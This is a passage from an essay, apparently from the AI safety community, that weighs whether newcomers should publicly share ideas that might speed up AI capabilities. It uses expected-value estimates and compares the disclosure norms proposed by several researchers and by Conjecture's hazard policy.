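The low end of the range for newness is based on Millidge's experience, and the high end on the variety of specific details. The top of the range for working at scale is the generous estimate for published researchers. Nobody has measured how often labs use a working idea from a stranger, so the range for that is a guess. The shortest speed-up is for a 10% saving that reaches a lab a week early, and the longest is a couple of years, the top of the range for RLHF.

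Each of the three probabilities changes the answer by a factor of 25 to 30, while the speed-up changes it by a factor of about 1,000. The answer is less than a tenth of a second with all four inputs at their lowest and two weeks with all four at their highest. Neither extreme is likely, because all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. A newcomer who wants a better estimate should focus less on whether the idea works than on how much it would matter if it did and how soon someone else would find it.

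The rule also assumes that a day of extra research makes up for a day of lost time, which some researchers dispute. Steven Byrnes argues in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* that some safety work needs years of calendar time however many people join in. Researchers have to refine confusing concepts, build and debug tools, and persuade colleagues who disagree. If an essential line of research needs 25 consecutive years and advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing AI forward by two years leaves too little time to finish the research, even if researchers save a great deal of effort elsewhere.

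Someone who finds this convincing could count each lost day as five. The untested idea's expected harm would then be 7.5 researcher-days, more than its expected benefit of 3.5. But 1 in 2,000 is probably too high for an idea posted without code. If 10% of such ideas are new, 2% of those work, and labs use 3% of those that work, the chance of harm is about 1 in 17,000. The expected harm is then 0.9 researcher-days even with the fivefold weight, so sharing is worthwhile again.

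### Whether small pushes add up

Leake rejected this kind of weighing in the May 2024 post, arguing that any push in the wrong direction is bad, however small. In Leake's view, the overall danger depends on many small effects, so everyone can help by not adding to it. Leake applied this even to ideas that are already public, saying that if a ship has 85% sailed, nobody should help it reach 87%.

Small losses of time add up. If 10,000 newcomers each post an idea that loses the field 22 minutes, the total is about 150 days. One LessWrong participant guessed that norms about sharing could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, and thereby change the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Anyone who accepts that guess can't dismiss a post merely because its effect is too small to see.

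But the benefits add up in the same way. If each of the 10,000 posts also gives the field 30 minutes of safety progress, the benefit is 208 days and the posts do more good than harm. If each gives 10 minutes, the benefit is 69 days and they do more harm than good. Multiplying both sides by 10,000 doesn't change which is larger, so the argument for counting small harms applies equally to small benefits.

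Leake also told readers to ask whether their work helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, which is close to the break-even rule. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the benefit. Leake thought published AI research almost never passes this test, partly because far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it.

Another participant drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. If capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and the two groups are equally able, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10% even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities work. If safety researchers stopped publishing, safety research might slow by half. If advanced AI is ten years away, speeding up capabilities progress by 10% would leave about nine years for safety work. Halving the speed of safety research would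 leave the full ten years, but researchers would get only five years' worth of work done.

Someone replied that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to the number of people doing it, citing RLHF. That is a fair objection to the 10% limit, though RLHF is weak evidence about newcomers' posts.

Leake's position can still be defended if public safety work has almost no value, because the benefit counted in the rule is then close to zero and even a 1 in 17,000 chance of harm is a reason to keep quiet. LawrenceC suspected that the main disagreement was over the value of this work, and said that he too would want people to stop if he thought alignment work did nothing for alignment. The rule can't persuade someone who holds that view, because base rates for newcomers' ideas aren't evidence about whether safety research works.

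### What silence costs

*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a LessWrong essay, collects examples of what it calls individual withdrawal. People decide on their own, rather than under a government ban or an agreement between labs, to turn down jobs, withhold research or avoid AI altogether so as not to speed it up. The essay argues that this can't stop AI development and slows it only slightly, while it makes safety research worse and cuts safety researchers off from the people building the systems.

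The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default. Someone who took part later called this secrecy overly cautious. They had feared that two senior colleagues' way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work, but thought in hindsight that they had too little evidence for this and should have shared more.

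The essay leaves readers to estimate how much withdrawal slows AI down, so it is better evidence that silence has downsides than that the downsides outweigh the benefits. Byrnes commented that the essay exaggerated. He pointed out that people outside MIRI don't know what MIRI kept secret, so they can't judge whether the secrecy was right. He also objected to the essay's advice to stop worrying about timelines entirely. Some actions speed up AI a great deal for a tiny safety benefit, and people who refuse to consider timelines won't recognise those cases.

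For a newcomer, the most immediate drawback of caution is losing the criticism that Millidge described. Even Conjecture, whose published policy on hazardous information is among the strictest, acknowledged this drawback. It wrote in the policy that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food", and that all their value comes from sharing them.

Too much caution may also lead newcomers to abandon safety work. The essay argued that researchers can't work out how to align a general intelligence without learning something about how to build one. If so, people who avoid every project that might help capabilities will avoid most of the promising safety projects. A newcomer who drops a three-month safety project over a 1 in 2,000 risk gives up about 60 days of work to save the field an expected 1.5 days. Even if a newcomer's day of work is worth only a tenth of an experienced researcher's,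 the abandoned work is worth 6 days, four times what dropping it saves.

Worse, people can start avoiding whole subjects. In another LessWrong post, one writer compared the forum to a place where people treat certain true ideas as too risky to say aloud. The writer had noticed people keeping quiet even about published work, such as a paper they considered a big advance. People often dropped a line of thought when it came too close to capabilities, which made it harder to reason together about related questions.

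In the exchange with Leake, one participant who was learning the basics of deep learning said he had been writing posts about what he learned. Another told him that the posts did more harm than good, and that he should keep working but discuss his work only in private messages. Labs already know introductory material, so they would almost certainly learn nothing new from such posts. A newcomer who followed this advice would learn less about what is already known, so more of their own ideas would look new and dangerous to them.

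Keeping ideas private also makes it harder to start a career. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan point out in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that publishing is the most obvious way for people without an established reputation to get an organisation's attention. An experienced researcher can keep an idea private and still have a job and colleagues to discuss it with, but many newcomers have neither.

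### Where others have drawn the line

Millidge proposed that people should call an idea hazardous only if it meets four conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that it advances capabilities substantially, meaning by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
2. It works in real systems at scale.
3. The machine learning community doesn't already know it.
4. It has no safety use that would offset the help it gives to capabilities.

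The second condition exempts nearly every idea a newcomer might have, because newcomers can't afford tests at scale. This exemption is reasonable for untested ideas but too permissive for a gain that a newcomer has confirmed several times in small models. A lab could run the large test itself, so the newcomer's lack of one wouldn't protect anyone. The fourth condition may also exempt too much, since cheaper training helps safety researchers run their experiments as well.

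Byrnes objected that the second condition would miss dangerous theory. He also suggested replacing the fourth with the question of whether capabilities researchers would eventually find and publish the idea anyway. If they would, a safety researcher can work on something else until they do, and then use the idea freely.

He defends this strategy in more detail in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*. Other safety researchers sometimes ask him how he thinks advanced AI will work, because knowing would help their research. He declines because he thinks his opinions are either wrong or dangerous, and tells them that many useful safety projects don't depend on the answer. If a lab discovers the idea and keeps it secret, its own safety team can do the work that depends on it. A commenter replied that many researchers think nobody can solve an engineering problem without discussing it freely.

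Byrnes's strategy of waiting before posting an idea suits an experienced researcher better than a newcomer. He argues that waiting loses nothing if the idea is wrong, but a newcomer with a wrong idea would gain the most from being told so. The argument that others will publish the idea anyway doesn't settle the decision either. If they would publish it next month, posting it now speeds up AI by at most a month, and waiting delays any safety work that needs it by only a month. If they wouldn't publish it for ten years, posting could do far more harm, but waiting would also delay that safety work by ten years. Waiting is clearly better only when the idea has little safety use or the newcomer can get criticism privately.

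Conjecture drew its line much further towards secrecy. Its policy lists five things that employees should presume to be hazardous:

- code that trains networks faster
- a new technique for doing so
- a specific new theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that the company has used a published technique to train networks faster
- the fact that the company is interested in doing so

The last two items depend on the speaker's reputation. When a company that trains large models adopts a published method, competitors learn that people with relevant experience think it works, but they learn almost nothing from a newcomer's enthusiasm for the same paper. Conjecture also made any new project secret by default if it could conceivably advance capabilities. That rule would cover most of what a newcomer might try in machine learning.

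Yet the policy has an exception that resembles the break-even rule. Employees may discuss an idea without treating it as secret if they think it would help alignment and has only a small chance of improving capabilities.

LawrenceC made an exception for tricks that need few resources and have passed small or medium-sized experiments, and asked people to reconsider publishing them. This exception is closest to the two cases worked out above.

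| Proposed by | Untested trick | Gain confirmed in small tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leake | Keep private | Keep private |
| Conjecture | Keep private, unless the chance of a gain is small and the idea helps alignment | Keep private |
| Byrnes | Probably harmless from an unknown person | Consider waiting until others publish it |
| LawrenceC | Little reason to worry | Reconsider publishing |
| Millidge | Share | Share, unless it meets all four conditions |

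We inferred some of these entries from more general statements. The proposals disagree most about untested tricks, where the chance of harm is lowest and feedback is most useful. Of the five, only Millidge would normally have people publish a gain confirmed in small tests.

### A default for each kind of idea

The break-even rule gives different answers for different kinds of idea. The table uses invented chances and the 1,000 researchers assumed earlier.

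| Kind of idea | Chance of harm | Speed-up of advanced AI | Cost in researcher-days | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague proposal | 1 in 50,000 | 3 days | 0.06 | Share |
| Specific untested trick | 1 in 2,000 | 3 days | 1.5 | Search the literature, then share |
| Gain confirmed in repeated tests, with code | 1 in 20 | 3 days | 150 | Hold back and ask someone experienced |
| Obscure theory | 1 in 1,000,000 | 730 days | 0.7 | Share, unless it fills a gap that specialists recognise |

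A vague proposal, such as giving models a better memory, leaves nearly all the work of developing it to the reader. Labs have almost certainly considered it at that level of detail. A newcomer can post it and expect to learn what others have tried.

An hour or two of searching is worthwhile for a specific untested trick because it may show that the idea is old. If the search finds nothing, the newcomer can still post the idea. An idea that would cut training costs by 90% deserves more care than one that would cut them by 10%. By the same arithmetic, a lab that got the 90% idea 30 days early would save 27 days' worth of computation, which raises the expected harm to 13.5 researcher-days if the chance of harm stays the same. That chance should be lower, since large gains are much rarer than small ones, but showing such an idea to one experienced person first takes very little effort.

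A newcomer should normally hold back only when a test has shown a gain, and more firmly the better the test. A gain from a single small run might have a 1 in 500 chance of doing harm, which would amount to a loss of six researcher-days. In that case the newcomer could ask for criticism of the idea without posting the code. If the gain has survived several runs against a strong baseline, the code and the graph would be most useful to a lab, and the newcomer should keep both private until someone with more experience has seen them.

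Obscure theory is the hardest kind of idea to judge, because its expected effect is a tiny probability multiplied by a long speed-up. If the probability is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, the expected speed-up rises from 0.7 researcher-days to 73. Newcomers can't tell by introspection which probability applies to their idea. If the idea is a worked-out result that solves a problem specialists already recognise, rather than a loose analogy between brains and neural networks, that is a reason to use the higher probability and consult one of those specialists before posting.

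Experienced researchers give newcomers broadly similar advice. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend caution by default, mainly because nobody can take back something published on the internet. But they make an exception for a first project without a mentor, which they think is very unlikely to do much harm. They suggest that anyone still worried contact someone more senior. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion they include, thinks newcomers worry about this far too much. All three were writing about research into how neural networks work, so their reassurance applies less directly to someone trying to make training cheaper.

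Because publication can't be reversed, asking first has an advantage that the break-even rule leaves out. A newcomer who waits a week for a reply can still post afterwards. But the group should be small. Conjecture's policy points out that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is only

> 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

With two people it is 90%. Finding even one suitable person may be difficult because, as Hobbhahn and Chan note, newcomers aren't usually in the circles where researchers share private drafts. Leake admitted that there was no system for sharing such work privately, and advised people to keep it to themselves or, if that was too hard, to stop thinking about AI and do something else.

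One alternative, proposed in the LessWrong post on self-censorship, is for trusted groups to publish an email address for capabilities ideas. The groups could require a working demonstration with each submission to discourage cranks. This would suit newcomers whose ideas have produced gains in tests, since they already have a demonstration and most need a private reader. It wouldn't help people with untested ideas, but they can usually post them publicly.

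### Whether to test the idea first

A newcomer could test an idea to find out whether it works, but testing a capabilities idea is itself capabilities work. LawrenceC thought that anyone who goes out of their way to run such a test should see it as an obvious sign that they have drifted away from safety research. The self-censorship post argued, by contrast, that writing and running code harms nobody if the results stay private.

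Testing an idea privately gives labs nothing, but it takes time that could have gone to safety work, and a positive result leaves the newcomer with a secret to keep.

The earlier example of a small test, which passed 80% of ideas that work and 20% of those that don't, shows when testing is worthwhile as a precaution. Suppose a newcomer tests every idea, shares the ones that fail and holds back the ones that pass. This avoids 80% of the expected harm from sharing an untested trick, or 1.2 of 1.5 researcher-days. But if 5% of ideas work, 23% of all ideas pass, and most of those are useless. Holding them back gives up 23% of the 3.5 researcher-days of benefit, or 0.8. The net gain is about 0.4 researcher-days per idea, so the test is worthwhile as a precaution only if it takes less time than that.

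A commenter may recognise an ordinary untested trick in minutes, and few fair tests are that quick. A newcomer therefore has little safety reason to test such a trick before asking for criticism. Testing makes more sense when the newcomer wants to learn how to run experiments or needs the result for a safety project. In either case, it helps to decide before running the test who will see a positive result, because it is harder to hold back once there is an exciting graph to show people.
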